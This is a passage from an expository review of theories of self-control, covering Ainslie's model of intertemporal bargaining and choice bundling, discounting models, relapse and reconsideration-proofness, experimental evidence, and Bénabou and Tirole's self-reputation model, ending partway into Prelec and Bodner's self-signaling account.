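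Schelling called an early version of this proposal the epitome of his subject. He drew on a 1982 analysis by the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, who showed that a contract might benefit the patient and still conflict with constitutional principles, including the ban on involuntary servitude. Some legal systems have since been more willing to accept such directives, and Dutch law has provided for them since 2008.

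Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers from 565 people in Britain who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and found that 82 percent supported self-binding directives and 12 percent rejected them. Most supporters said that illness distorted their thinking and decisions. Some opponents said that their thinking when unwell was also valid, or that the directives would violate their human rights.

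The survey can't settle whether one self is coercing another, because people were probably more likely to answer it when they were well. Schelling noticed the same bias in himself when he wrote about people who won't get out of bed. He wrote only while awake, so the self that might have preferred to stay in bed had no say.

One reply is that the manic woman still has the values she had before, but can no longer act on them properly because she misjudges risks and forgets how earlier episodes ended, so she is not a rival with equal standing. This account fits what most supporters in the survey said about themselves. It fits less well if someone consistently values her manic periods, perhaps for the energy or creativity they bring, and disowns them only when she is depressed.

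Another reply is that refusing to honour the directive often just postpones coercion. If the episode gets worse, doctors may detain her anyway, by which time she may have lost her job or savings. With a directive, she at least decides in advance which signs should trigger treatment and which treatments she will accept. Safeguards can also reduce the risk that she binds herself unwisely. A doctor can confirm that she understands the directive when she signs it, and an independent doctor can check that the signs she listed have appeared.

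The hardest cases come early in an episode, when treatment could prevent the most harm but the patient may still be able to give coherent reasons for refusing it. The directive makes the most difference at this stage, because many legal systems allow doctors to treat her without one once she has clearly lost the capacity to decide.

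## How can successive selves keep a bargain without outside enforcement?

A psychiatric directive needs a doctor who will enforce it, but most resolutions have no outside enforcer. A man who gives up drinking can walk into a bar the next evening, and only he can hold himself to his decision, even though he now wants a drink. Some people still manage to quit this way. Ainslie explains this by treating personal rules as bargains among a person's successive selves, each of which keeps the bargain because it has something to lose by breaking it.

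### Choosing a whole series at once

The explanation starts with the shape of the hyperbolic discount curve. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with k = 0.003 per day. Suppose a woman can have $450 now or $900 in a year. The $900 is worth 900/(1 + 0.003 × 365) = $429.59 to her now, so she takes the $450.

Now suppose she splits each sum into three yearly payments and chooses once between the two series. She can have payments of $150 now, in one year and in two years, or payments of $300 in one, two and three years.

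| When paid | Weight | Value of $150 payments | Value of $300 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 150.00 | – |
| 1 year | 0.477 | 71.60 | 143.20 |
| 2 years | 0.313 | 47.02 | 94.04 |
| 3 years | 0.233 | – | 70.01 |
| Total | | 268.62 | 307.25 |

She now prefers the larger, later payments, although they are still twice as large as the smaller ones and still come a year after them. Choosing between whole series like this is called bundling. It helps because a single choice involves only the first year of delay, which takes away more than half of a reward's value. A series also involves later years, which take away smaller shares. The second year takes away about a third of what remains, and the third about a quarter.

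Bundling would not change an exponential discounter's mind. If she also valued $900 in a year at $429.59, each year of delay would multiply a reward's value by 0.477. The $150 series would be worth $255.78 to her and the $300 series $244.18. Each $300 payment would be worth 2 × 0.477, or about 0.955, times the $150 payment it replaces, and adding more pairs would not change that ratio.

Ainslie argues that bundling also supports hyperbolic over β–δ discounting. He imagines four rewards of 10, spaced 10 days apart, and discounting so steep that the first, 10 days away, is now worth only 1. Under hyperbolic discounting, the four together are worth 2.15. Under exponential discounting, or β–δ discounting with an equally steep δ, they are worth 1.11, hardly more than the first alone.

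But this result depends on the steep δ. If β is 0.48 and δ is 1, the woman values $900 in a year at $432, so she takes $450 now instead. Yet she chooses the $300 series, which she values at $432, over the $150 series, which she values at only $294. Ainslie answers that people are born with steep discount curves, so setting δ close to 1 assumes the patience that a theory of self-control should explain.

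### Why each self would rather cheat

Students and rats become more patient when one choice settles a whole series, but outside a laboratory people usually face temptations one at a time. The woman will choose again next year and the year after. Today she would prefer to take the $150 and have her later selves wait for the $300. The table shows how much all three choices together are worth to her today.

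| | Later selves wait | Later selves take $150 |
|---|---|---|
| She waits now | 307.25 | 261.82 |
| She takes $150 now | 314.06 | 268.62 |

Whatever her later selves do, she gains $6.80 by taking the money now. But if they all reason the same way, she ends up with $268.62 instead of $307.25. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but they all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.

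When two people play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each can discourage the other from defecting by threatening to retaliate. Successive selves also share an interest in future cooperation, but a later self can't punish an earlier one, because the earlier self is gone and has already had its reward.

In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, Ainslie illustrates what can replace punishment with an imaginary game show, which he described to a conference audience in 2003. He would go along the rows and ask each person to say "cooperate" or "defect". A defector would get one euro, while a cooperator would earn ten cents each for herself and everyone else in the room. The game would stop without warning sometime after the twentieth player.

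Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so it pays only if it causes more than nine later players to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. Each player moves only once, so nobody can retaliate. But a player who has just heard several others defect has little reason to expect much cooperation from the rest, so she defects too and takes the euro. An early defector can therefore lose money because later players defect, even though none of them wants to punish her.

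### Today's choice as a forecast

A person trying to predict whether she will resist a temptation next week can look at what she does today. When that prediction in turn affects today's choice, Ainslie calls the process recursive self-prediction. For the woman, it is worth $45.43 today if her later selves wait instead of taking the $150. She should therefore wait now, giving up the $6.80, if that raises their chance of waiting by more than 15 percentage points.

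Ainslie and Monterosso use a thought experiment in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* to isolate the motive for refusing a single cigarette. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does today. Refusing today's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. Abstaining today seems worth the effort only if her future smoking is still in doubt, which suggests that she values abstaining as a precedent.

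The philosopher Michael Bratman doubts that evidence about one's later choices is a reason to abstain, but in Ainslie's account today's choice also influences later ones, because later selves remember it. It has this influence only if the person is uncertain about her own character. Suppose the woman has waited every year so far and believes that waiting again would make her later selves 40 percentage points more likely to wait. If she gives in once, she begins to doubt her resolve and thinks waiting next time would raise the chance by only 10 points. That is too little to justify waiting, so she takes the money again and has even more reason for doubt. Her later self gives in because it has less to lose by doing so, not because it wants to punish the earlier one.

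The forecast can also change while she is deciding. Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, describes a dieter looking at a tempting dish. She expects to resist it, which makes the benefits of her diet seem more likely and gives her more to lose. Then she thinks of a plausible excuse and realises that she may use it and later regard the meal as a lapse. This makes her less confident in the diet and gives her less reason to resist. A small change in her confidence can decide whether she eats the dish. Ainslie suggests that such choices feel free because even she can't predict them just from knowing what she wants.

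A lapse also seems to do more damage than a later success repairs. The Victorian psychologist Alexander Bain thought that one defeat could undo many victories. Ainslie and his colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a computer game that gave players false reports of their partners' moves. Reported defections reduced the players' cooperation more, and for longer, than later reports of cooperation restored it. This is only indirect evidence about self-control, because the players thought they were dealing with someone else.

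### Why clear lines hold

A personal rule resembles an unwritten treaty. Ainslie compares it to the way countries avoid using nuclear weapons. No world government enforces this restraint, but each country has reason to fear that using even one weapon would lead to wider nuclear war. The boundary is easy to recognise because using one weapon is obviously different from using none.

Someone who has given up alcohol has a similarly clear boundary. If she allows herself a drink on New Year's Eve because it would not threaten her sobriety for the rest of the year, she could use the same reasoning for her birthday, then a friend's birthday, and then Saturdays. Once she allows an exception, it is hard to find another obvious place to stop. Someone on a diet has no boundary as clear as total abstinence, because she has to eat something. If she breaks one diet, she can always find another that seems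 just as reasonable.

Ainslie cites evidence that most smokers eventually quit for good, as do about half of alcoholics, while only about 5 percent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. These figures fit his theory but support it only weakly. The body responds to weight loss with more hunger, while nicotine withdrawal fades, so dieting might be harder even if it had as clear a boundary as quitting smoking.

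Exceptions are safer if they are rare and hard to extend. A big meal at Thanksgiving doesn't have to ruin a diet, because the holiday comes once a year and the dieter doesn't choose the date. "I had a hard day" is a more dangerous excuse, since she can use it whenever she likes. Ainslie interprets Alcoholics Anonymous's advice to admit helplessness the same way. An alcoholic who accepts that she can't manage exceptions has to treat every drink as a threat to her whole sobriety.

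Clear boundaries may also explain why some people handle money more patiently than food or sleep. Because money is easy to count, a person can adopt a rule of discounting it exponentially and check whether she is following it. Ainslie adds that the discount rate can't be so low that she is constantly tempted to break the rule.

Not every regular habit is a bargain of this kind. Ainslie gives the example of putting tomorrow's work by the front door. If he does it only to find things quickly, he can switch to a more convenient system without hesitation. If he does it to stop himself from putting the work off, changing the system may make him uneasy, because he suspects he is making an excuse.

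### When one lapse ends the rule

In a simple model of the fear of relapse, a person with β–δ discounting chooses in each period whether to abstain, which is worth 0, or indulge, which brings her a benefit b immediately and a harm c one period later. Her rule is to abstain as long as she has never lapsed, and she expects to indulge in every period after a first lapse.

Indulging now is worth b − βδc to her, apart from its effect on later choices. An indulgence t periods from now is worth βδ^t(b − δc), because both its benefit and its cost are in the future. If she lapses now, the indulgences in all later periods add up to βδ(b − δc)/(1 − δ). She will therefore abstain if

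b − βδc ≤ βδ(δc − b)/(1 − δ).

The left side is her gain from indulging today, and the right side is her loss from the relapse that would follow. Suppose b = 1, c = 1.5, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95. She would gain 0.29 by indulging and lose 4.04 from the relapse, so she abstains. If today's choice had no effect on later ones, she would indulge every time for the 0.29 gain.

The relapse doesn't have to be permanent to deter her. Two further periods of indulgence would mean a loss of 0.39, which is enough to stop her. She also doesn't have to be certain that a lapse would end the rule, since a 7 percent chance of permanent relapse is enough. But a good excuse can lower the chance she assigns to relapse below that level. If she is 95 percent sure that a drink on New Year's Eve won't affect her later choices, the expected loss from relapse is only 0.20, so she has the drink.

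The argument fails if she knows which period will be the last. In that period she has no later choices to protect, so she indulges. Reasoning backwards from there, she finds that abstaining protects nothing in any earlier period either.

*Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory* (Brown, 2008) avoids this problem by assuming that giving in makes the next temptation stronger and resisting makes it weaker. Today's choice then affects what later selves want as well as what they expect, so it can set a precedent even if the number of periods is fixed. But the person may put off resisting because she knows she will resist later anyway.

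### Can a later self simply start again?

After a lapse, a person has the same choices ahead of her as before. The lapse will still harm her, but no decision can change that. If abstaining for good was the best plan yesterday, it is still the best plan today, so she could simply start again. But if she foresees this before the lapse, the threat of relapse no longer deters her. With the numbers above, she will indulge if she is more than 93 percent sure that she can return to the rule afterwards. Her later selves can reason in the same way, so she may never return to it.

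The economist Narayana Kocherlakota proposed a test for such plans in *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996). As Nozawa (2015), in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, explains, a plan has to meet three conditions:

- No self can gain by departing from it for one period.
- Its value to the self in charge is the same whatever has happened before.
- No other plan that meets these conditions has a higher value.

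The threat of permanent relapse fails the second condition because the self that comes after a lapse would rather resume abstaining. Leaving aside the harm from past indulgence, that self values abstaining from now on at 0 and permanent relapse at 0.29 − 4.04 = −3.75.

A milder relapse can pass the test. Suppose the person can indulge partially, with benefits and harms in proportion. After a lapse, she indulges fully in the next period and then 61 percent as much in each period as in the one before. Each self in the relapse gains as much from its own indulgence as it loses from the later ones, so the relapse is worth 0 to it, the same as a fresh start. But when she is deciding whether to lapse, the whole relapse is still in the future, and she would lose 0.48 from it, more than the 0.29 she would gain by lapsing. She therefore abstains.

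Real relapses are unlikely to follow such a schedule, because each self is indifferent between continuing the relapse and ending it, and so has no positive reason to do its part. Ainslie's account suggests a more plausible answer, because a relapse doesn't depend on anyone deciding to carry out a threat. A lapse gives the person evidence that she may not keep the rule, and she can't restore her confidence just by announcing a fresh start, especially if several earlier ones have failed.

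Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2015), in *Poverty and Self-Control*, apply the threat of relapse to saving by people who use β–δ discounting and can borrow only a limited amount. Their 2013 working paper treats Ainslie's personal rules as equilibria in which no self can gain by departing from the plan. They find that people who start with few assets may be unable to control their spending and remain poor, while people who start with more can keep accumulating wealth. One possible explanation is that people close to their borrowing limit have little left to lose from a spending spree, so the threat of one does little to deter them. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that even temporary help with saving could have lasting effects. The argument requires people to believe that one lapse would lead to more overspending, which they may not believe if they expect to start saving again.

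### What rules cost

An exponential discounter would not need these bargains. She could judge each cigarette or purchase on its merits and follow her plan without worrying about precedents. People who rely on personal rules have to worry about precedents, and Ainslie and Monterosso argue that this can make willpower harmful.

One drawback is rigidity. A dieter may refuse a sandwich that would do her no harm because she is unsure whether she will later regard it as a lapse. If she does this often enough, she may care more about whether a meal is allowed than whether she enjoys it. Ainslie and Monterosso compare this to the rigidity of law. England developed courts of equity to correct the unfair results of applying legal rules too strictly, but a person who enforces her own rules has to judge when she is being too strict.

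A lapse can also lead to repeated failure in one area of life. Someone who has lapsed wants to protect her confidence in the rest of her self-control, so she looks for something special about the occasion. She may decide that she can't stop eating doughnuts once she has started, or that she always panics when she speaks in public. This limits the damage elsewhere, but she comes to expect failure in that one area. She then has little to lose by giving in, so she does, and each failure confirms her expectation. Ainslie and Monterosso think that some phobias and addictions persist in this way. The theory that willpower tires like a muscle doesn't explain why someone would repeatedly fail in one situation while controlling herself well in others.

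Rules also give people a reason not to notice their lapses. Ainslie and Monterosso compare this to a country that has threatened to go to war if a rival crosses a certain line. If the rival crosses it, the country may pretend not to notice, because it wants neither a war nor a reputation for empty threats. A person on a strict budget may lose track of small purchases, since admitting to them would weaken her confidence in the budget. Her wish to spend and her wish to preserve the rule both give her a reason to overlook them. She has to do this without realising it, because catching herself would also weaken her confidence.

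Finally, rules can become compulsions. It is easier to check whether one has saved $500 this month than whether one has been a good friend, so a rule about saving is easier to enforce. Someone who relies heavily on rules may therefore pursue goals she can measure and neglect others she values more. Ainslie and Monterosso give the example of a miser who is too strict about thrift to invest well. The miser may sense that her rule is making her worse off, but fear that she would lose control of her spending if she relaxed it.

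Ainslie and Monterosso suggest that an occasional binge may sometimes serve a person's long-term interests. An alcoholic who is very inhibited when sober may get some of the emotional pleasure that her rules exclude from drinking. This might explain why she tolerates her relapses, but it doesn't show that they are good for her, since she might do better with less restrictive rules. The evidence for these side effects comes largely from clinical observation, which makes it hard to tell whether strict rules cause rigidity or result from it.

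## Is there evidence that people bargain with their future selves?

Ainslie's account of personal rules depends on two claims. The first is that people are more patient when a single choice settles a whole series of rewards. The second is that people tie their choices together even when nothing forces them to, because they treat today's choice as a precedent for later ones. Experiments on rats and people support the first claim fairly well, but this isn't enough to show that people bargain with themselves, since a pension plan also settles many choices at once without any such bargain. There is much less evidence for the second claim.

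### When one choice settles several

In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) gave eight rats a choice between two levers. One delivered 25 to 150 microlitres of sugar water immediately, depending on the session, and the other delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. Each press produced one reward in half of the 72 sessions, and in the rest it produced the same reward three times, in six-second cycles, before the rat could choose again.

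When the immediate reward was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres, the rats chose the delayed one more often if each press produced three rewards. With other amounts, they strongly preferred one lever in both conditions. Hyperbolic discounting predicts this kind of shift. If the discount parameter k is a third per second, a rat should be indifferent between 75 microlitres now and 150 in three seconds. With three rewards per press, each immediate reward should have to be about 90 microlitres for the rat to be indifferent. Fullness probably doesn't explain the shift, because the rats earned about as many rewards per session from their choices in both conditions (54 and 56).

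Rats were less patient when each lever press earned one reward than when a single press determined all three. With one reward per press, a rat could have got almost the same series by choosing the delayed lever three times in a row. If it had treated each press as a precedent for later ones, it should have been about as patient in both conditions. Rats therefore seem to respond when the experiment links rewards together, but not to make that link themselves.

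Kirby and Guastello (2001) found a similar effect in students. In one experiment, students chose between a smaller portion of food sooner and a larger one later, a choice they would face weekly for five weeks. In the first week, they were more likely to choose the larger portion if that choice also settled the other four weeks. Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues (2011) ran a similar experiment that included smokers, with choices two weeks apart. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* includes four experiments on bundling, three of which found that it made people more patient.

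Stein and colleagues tested larger bundles on 302 smokers, using hypothetical money. They first estimated the delay at which $900 lost half its value for each smoker, and then used that delay as the gap between payments. One choice settled 1, 3 or 9 payments, but the later payments always added up to $900. The program adjusted the earlier payments until the smoker was roughly indifferent. Because the delays matched each smoker's own impatience, each discount formula predicts the same answers for everyone:

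| Payments settled by one choice | Earlier total worth as much as the later $900, if hyperbolic | If exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450 | $450 |
| 3 | $532 | $450 |
| 9 | $614 | $450 |

The smokers valued the later payments more when one choice covered three or nine of them, but bundling nine had no clearly larger effect than bundling three. Their answers for a single payment averaged more than $540 instead of $450, so the first task had probably overestimated their impatience. *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) had used the same three bundle sizes with 252 people from the general population. In that study, larger bundles had larger effects, close to the predictions of hyperbolic discounting.

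Half of the smokers chose between losses instead of gains, and bundling affected them more. It made them more willing to accept a smaller loss early to avoid a larger one later. The hyperbolic formula treats gains and losses alike, so it can't explain why bundling had a larger effect on losses. Stein and colleagues suggest that dread may contribute, because people dislike waiting for a loss as well as suffering it.

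These results support the claim about series, though β–δ discounting can produce a similar effect. They provide little evidence about personal rules, because the experimenters made the choices binding.

### When the link is only a suggestion

Studies by Kirby and Guastello and by Hofmeyr and colleagues each included a group that could choose freely each time but heard a prediction before the first choice. In the Hofmeyr study, this group heard that what somebody chooses one week is "often what they go on choosing in later weeks". People who heard such a prediction were more patient than those who chose freely without hearing one, but less patient than those whose first choice was binding.

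This is the closest laboratory evidence that a forecast can partly replace a binding commitment, but the experimenters supplied the forecast. If people already treated their choices as precedents, hearing that choices tend to repeat should have made little difference. The more the suggestion helped, the less people must have been bundling their choices on their own. They may also have taken it as a hint that they ought to choose the later reward. Ainslie (2021) accepts in *Willpower with and without effort* that the effects of short series of small rewards have not been dramatic. People may save their personal rules for choices that matter more to them than an experimenter's payments.

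Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann (2019) tried to observe self-prediction more directly. They had 200 adults do long, boring tasks in two sessions a week apart. Two days before each session, participants stated how much they intended to do and guessed how much they would actually do. Before the first, they also estimated how much they would revise these figures for the second. Someone who treats today's effort as evidence about next week's should expect to revise them, but participants showed little awareness of the connection. Ainslie reasonably objects that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their stated intentions as resolutions, but he knew of no other experiment that had tried to make self-prediction visible.

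Relapses provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Psychologists have reported that when drinkers, dieters and smokers lapse once after a period of abstinence, they often suddenly lose confidence, which is called the abstinence violation effect. Many recovering alcoholics believe that one drink biologically triggers an irresistible craving. Ainslie cites a 1977 experiment by Stephen Maisto and colleagues in which people experienced craving when they believed they had drunk alcohol, whether or not they had. This fits the idea that a lapse does harm because people take it as evidence of how they will behave later. But the belief could also trigger craving as a learned cue, without any prediction about later behaviour.

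### Two people in place of two selves

It is hard to measure how a person's choices and her forecasts of her later choices affect each other. John Monterosso, Ainslie and their colleagues (2002) therefore studied pairs of people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player's expectations about her partner stood in for a person's expectations about her later selves.

In the computer game, players received false reports of their partners' moves. If both players had been cooperating, one false report of defection reduced cooperation for many rounds, but if both had been defecting, one false report of cooperation had no significant effect beyond the next round. Wang and Monterosso compare the lasting damage from one false report of defection to the abstinence violation effect.

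The fall in cooperation could come from retaliation instead of lost confidence, because a player can punish a partner she thinks has defected, which a later self cannot do to an earlier one. In a commentary on Ainslie's 2021 article, Sam Maglio and Hal Hershfield argue that a better model would be the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. The present self would be the dictator, and all the future selves together would be the recipient.

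Ainslie thinks the dictator game leaves out the process he wants to explain, because if the future selves are a single passive recipient, the present self has no reason to worry about what they will do. He prefers his game for a roomful of people. That game shows that precedents can matter without punishment, but not that people treat their own choices as precedents.

### Could any result count against the theory?

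The journal published 26 commentaries alongside Ainslie's article. In one of them, *Increasing resolution in the mechanisms of resolve*, Bulley and Schacter (2021) argue that Ainslie leaves the mental process so vague that his theory is hard to disprove. He allows recursive self-prediction to be an explicit contract with oneself, a vague awareness, or something a person never represents to herself.

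Suppose a careful experiment finds that people refuse a piece of chocolate because they think even its small harm outweighs the pleasure, and they report no thoughts about their later behaviour. Bulley and Schacter point out that Ainslie could still say these people were bargaining without knowing it.

The theory could be made more precise by specifying how a person keeps a rule, such as one against drinking on weeknights. She might have to imagine herself failing in future, using memories of particular past failures, or she might just know that giving in now makes giving in later more likely. If she has to imagine it, resolving not to drink should activate the brain regions people use to remember events and imagine new ones. People with damage to the hippocampus, who often have trouble imagining the future, should then find it hard to start keeping a resolution. They might have less trouble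 maintaining one that had already become a habit.

Ainslie replies that vivid imagination is probably unnecessary. A person only has to notice that "defection sooner implies defection later". He points to some people with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder or autism, who show rigid self-control despite a reduced ability to imagine future events, though he admits that nobody has established what motivates that control. His reply makes the theory more definite about imagination, but he doesn't say what result would refute it, and he could also accept a finding that Bulley and Schacter's patients keep resolutions normally.

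Ainslie's thought experiments offer a better answer because they don't depend on what people can report. If a smoker learns from an angel that her future smoking is already settled, he expects her to have today's cigarette. Bulley and Schacter's chocolate refuser should still refuse if her later choices were settled, because the harm of one piece stays the same. The two explanations therefore predict different choices.

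The thought experiment tests only readers' intuitions. Wang and Monterosso share Ainslie's intuition, and cite studies of drug addiction and gambling in which both too little and too much confidence preceded failures of self-control, as the theory predicts. But people with little confidence may also have stronger addictions, and people with too much may expose themselves to more temptation, either of which could explain the failures. A laboratory version would fix participants' later choices in advance and tell them so. If fear of setting a precedent had been making them patient, they should become less patient about the one choice they still controlled.

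The philosopher and economist Don Ross raises a different objection in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021). He accepts that people govern themselves by rules, but doubts that steep discounting explains why they need them. A bee that feeds at a safe patch instead of flying to a richer one may be avoiding wasps, not undervaluing later food. Ross argues that humans have learned from their societies how to turn vague uncertainty into risks they can calculate, and that a person can apply the same methods to herself by acting as her own boss. Ainslie answers that animals still discount hyperbolically over many trials with delays of seconds. If Ross is right, evidence for personal rules would not support Ainslie's explanation of them.

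### Looking for resolve in the brain

Ainslie proposes a test based on the difference between suppressing an urge and resolving against it. Suppression increases activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. Resolve is a belief about what is at stake, so it may have no distinctive brain activity. But if resolve lets a person wait with less suppression, this region should be less active while she waits.

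Molly Crockett and colleagues (2013) let men choose between a less attractive erotic picture immediately and a more attractive one up to ten seconds later. When the men waited, the region was less active if they had committed themselves in advance by removing the temptation than if they could still change their minds. Ainslie wants to know whether an internal commitment has the same effect. Because bundles invented in a laboratory probably matter too little to people, he suggests scanning people who already have a strict rule that applies only on certain days. For example, a smoker who abstains on the Sabbath could be scanned while looking at cigarettes on a Saturday and on a weekday.

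Lower activity on Saturday would be hard to interpret, though. The smoker might be protecting a precedent, or might not feel tempted that day. Ainslie also describes an experiment by Eran Magen and colleagues (2014) that only spelled out the zeros in each option, such as "$5 today and $0 in a month". People chose the later payment more often and, when they did, the same region was less active. Nobody had suggested that their choices were precedents, so greater patience with less suppression doesn't by itself indicate a bargain.

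### Habit, attention and imagining the future

Ross describes how he used to struggle every night not to drink a third glass of wine, but now stops at two without thinking about it. He could be keeping a bargain so secure that nothing tests it, or he could just have formed a habit. Massin and Gauchot (2021) argue that resolve always takes effort, and that supposedly effortless cases are habits left behind by earlier resolve. Ainslie thinks that whether we still call such a habit resolve is partly a question of usage.

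If repetition alone sustains a woman's daily run, missing a day should do about the same damage whatever the reason, but Ainslie expects the reason to matter. Skipping a run because of a storm should do little harm, since she can regard it as a legitimate exception, while skipping one because she doesn't feel like running should weaken the habit much more, even if she has run hundreds of times before.

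Attention and imagination are more serious alternative explanations for the laboratory results. Wang and Monterosso review experiments in which people became more patient when the amounts stood out more than the delays, or after they had thought about why people do things instead of how. In another experiment, reminders of events in people's own futures, such as a haircut appointment, made them more patient even though the events were unrelated to the choice. Telling people that their choices tend to repeat also makes them think about later weeks, which alone might explain why the suggestion worked.

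Wang and Monterosso doubt that a wider view is enough to break an old habit. A smoker who has wanted to quit for years already knows the harm smoking does. But the harm from one more cigarette is tiny, so she needs a reason to treat this one as important. Wang and Monterosso think people find that reason, without being taught to, when they notice that "just this last one" has failed many times before. They also say that the process is hard to study, that most experiments have modelled only parts of it, and that little is known about how the brain carries it out.

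They suggest that the explanations may work together, since thinking more abstractly could make it easier to see the link between one cigarette and a lifetime of smoking. Experimenters could still measure what the link adds. They could remind one group of the later weeks and tell another that people's choices in those weeks tend to match their first choice. If both groups became equally patient, telling people this would have added nothing.

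## Do people keep resolutions to prove something to themselves?

A smoker who thinks "if I give in now, I'll give in next week" needs a reason to believe the two choices are connected. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, suggest that she doesn't know how strong her will is and judges it by what she does. A lapse lowers her confidence in her willpower and makes later effort look pointless. Protecting that confidence, which Bénabou and Tirole call self-reputation, gives her a reason to resist today.

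### A weekend without cigarettes

Their model covers two periods, such as a Saturday and a Sunday, each with a morning and an afternoon. The players are the woman's four successive selves, and the numbers below are made up.

Each morning she can smoke freely, for an immediate benefit of a = 2, or try to abstain. If she tries, she faces a craving in the afternoon. Holding out causes her discomfort of c = 5 at the time and brings a later benefit of B = 10. If she gives in, she still gets a later benefit of b = 3 from the smoke-free morning.

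Her strength of will is β, the weight she gives in the afternoon to everything in the future. It is either 1 (strong) or 2/3 (weak), and it never changes. She finds out which it is when she feels the craving, but by the next morning she remembers only whether she smoked, not how bad the craving was. Each morning self therefore has to rely on ρ, the probability she assigns to being strong-willed.

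As with the report and the cinema, we can solve the game backwards.

On Sunday afternoon, a woman who resists smoking gains B − b = 7 later. If she is strong-willed, she compares this with a cost of 5 and abstains. If she is weak-willed, the cost feels like 5 ÷ (2/3) = 7.5, which is more than the gain, so she smokes.

On Sunday morning, smoking is tempting too. She counts later benefits at half their value (γ = 1/2), so the 2 feels like 4. She tries to abstain only if

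ρ(B − c) + (1 − ρ)b ≥ a/γ.

With these numbers, 5ρ + 3(1 − ρ) has to be at least 4, so she needs to be at least 50 percent confident. Her Saturday selves would want her to try even if she were sure to fail, because a smoke-free morning is worth 3 and smoking all day is worth only 2. They therefore want her to wake up confident on Sunday.

On Saturday afternoon, a weak-willed woman would gain 0.5 by smoking. But if she remembers the lapse on Sunday, she will know that she is weak-willed and won't try, which costs her 3 − 2 = 1. If λ is the chance that she remembers, and she doesn't otherwise discount Sunday, she can have a reason to abstain only if

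c/β − (B − b) ≤ λ(b − a), or 0.5 ≤ λ.

If she always remembers lapses and starts the weekend more than 50 percent confident that her will is strong, she abstains on Saturday whether it is strong or weak. She therefore learns nothing about her will from abstaining, but she is still confident enough to try again on Sunday.

If she starts at 40 percent, success has to raise her confidence. It can't if weak-willed people always abstain on Saturday, but if they never did, success would prove she was strong, and a weak-willed woman would want to abstain to pass as strong. In equilibrium, a weak-willed woman abstains two-thirds of the time, so success raises her confidence to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 50 percent. After a success she tries on Sunday half the time, so what she gains by abstaining on Saturday exactly equals the 0.5 she gives up. If she starts below about 17 percent, she doesn't try on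 Saturday. Game theorists call this a perfect Bayesian equilibrium because each self does the best it can given what the others do and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Outside help can backfire in this model. If a friend hides the cigarettes on Saturday, the woman with 40 percent confidence learns nothing about herself and doesn't try on Sunday. Without the friend's help, she would have had a 40 percent chance of trying.

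### Remembering the act but not the craving

The model works only if the woman remembers what she did better than how it felt. If she could remember her craving, she would already know how strong her will was and would learn nothing from a lapse. If she forgot both the craving and her lapses, she would have no reputation to protect.

Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, defend the assumption that people recall their actions more reliably than their feelings. They doubt that we learn as much from asking ourselves how badly we craved a cigarette yesterday as from asking whether we smoked it. They cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues in which people's later ratings of a painful procedure differed systematically from what they had reported during it. People also have a motive to misremember their feelings, which leave no physical evidence to check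 the memory against.

This is why a diary can be useful even though it can't stop anyone from smoking. In Bénabou and Tirole's account, someone trying to quit writes an entry when she succeeds and leaves the page blank when she fails, because inventing a convincing success takes too much effort. A blank page therefore reveals a lapse even though she never recorded it. They interpret paying by cheque in a similar way, citing Dilip Soman's finding that people remember their spending better when they have to write down the amount.

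### Excuses and rules that are too strict

A lapse is weaker evidence if the day was unusually hard. Suppose one day in ten brings a family crisis that raises the effort of holding out from 5 to 9. Holding out is then worth 10 − 9 = 1 and giving in is worth 3, so even a patient person should smoke. The chance of a crisis also makes trying less attractive, so she now needs to be about 56 percent confident on Sunday morning that she is patient.

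If she is 70 percent confident and can reliably recall whether Saturday was a crisis, she can follow a flexible rule of abstaining on ordinary days and smoking in a crisis. Smoking in a crisis doesn't lower her confidence, because she would have done so whether her will was strong or weak.

At 40 percent, the same excuse doesn't help. Suppose her will is in fact strong. If she smokes in the crisis, she stays at 40 percent and won't try on Sunday, which will then be worth 2. If she holds out, she proves that she is strong-willed, since a weak-willed woman would have smoked, and Sunday is then worth 4.8 to her on average. So she abstains on Saturday, even though abstaining does her more harm than good that day, because she gives up 2 to gain 2.8 on Sunday. An outsider might think she cares too much about the future, but she abstains because she is afraid that she cares too little about it.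 Bénabou and Tirole explain workaholism, miserliness and anorexia this way.

The flexible rule also fails if she can't trust her own excuses. A weak-willed woman could smoke on an ordinary Saturday and believe on Sunday that there had been a crisis. So she has to either refuse even good excuses or accept losing some control on ordinary days. Experimenters could test Bénabou and Tirole's prediction that easy excuses make weak-willed people more lax and strong-willed people more rigid.

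Some evidence suggests that people worry about being too strict with themselves. Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson (2002) asked people to choose in advance which prize they would take if they won a lottery. About 25 percent chose a luxury such as a massage over cash of equal or greater value. When the alternative to cash was credit towards groceries, only 8 percent turned down the cash. Those who chose the luxury said they feared they would spend the money on something like rent. This suggests they wanted protection from their own thrift, but it doesn't show that self-doubt had made them thrifty.

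### When good news about oneself is the reward

Bénabou and Tirole's smoker wants to think well of herself because it will help her on Sunday. In Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, the good news is a pleasure in itself. A person's total satisfaction from an action is

satisfaction from the outcome + w × (value of self-image after acting − value before),

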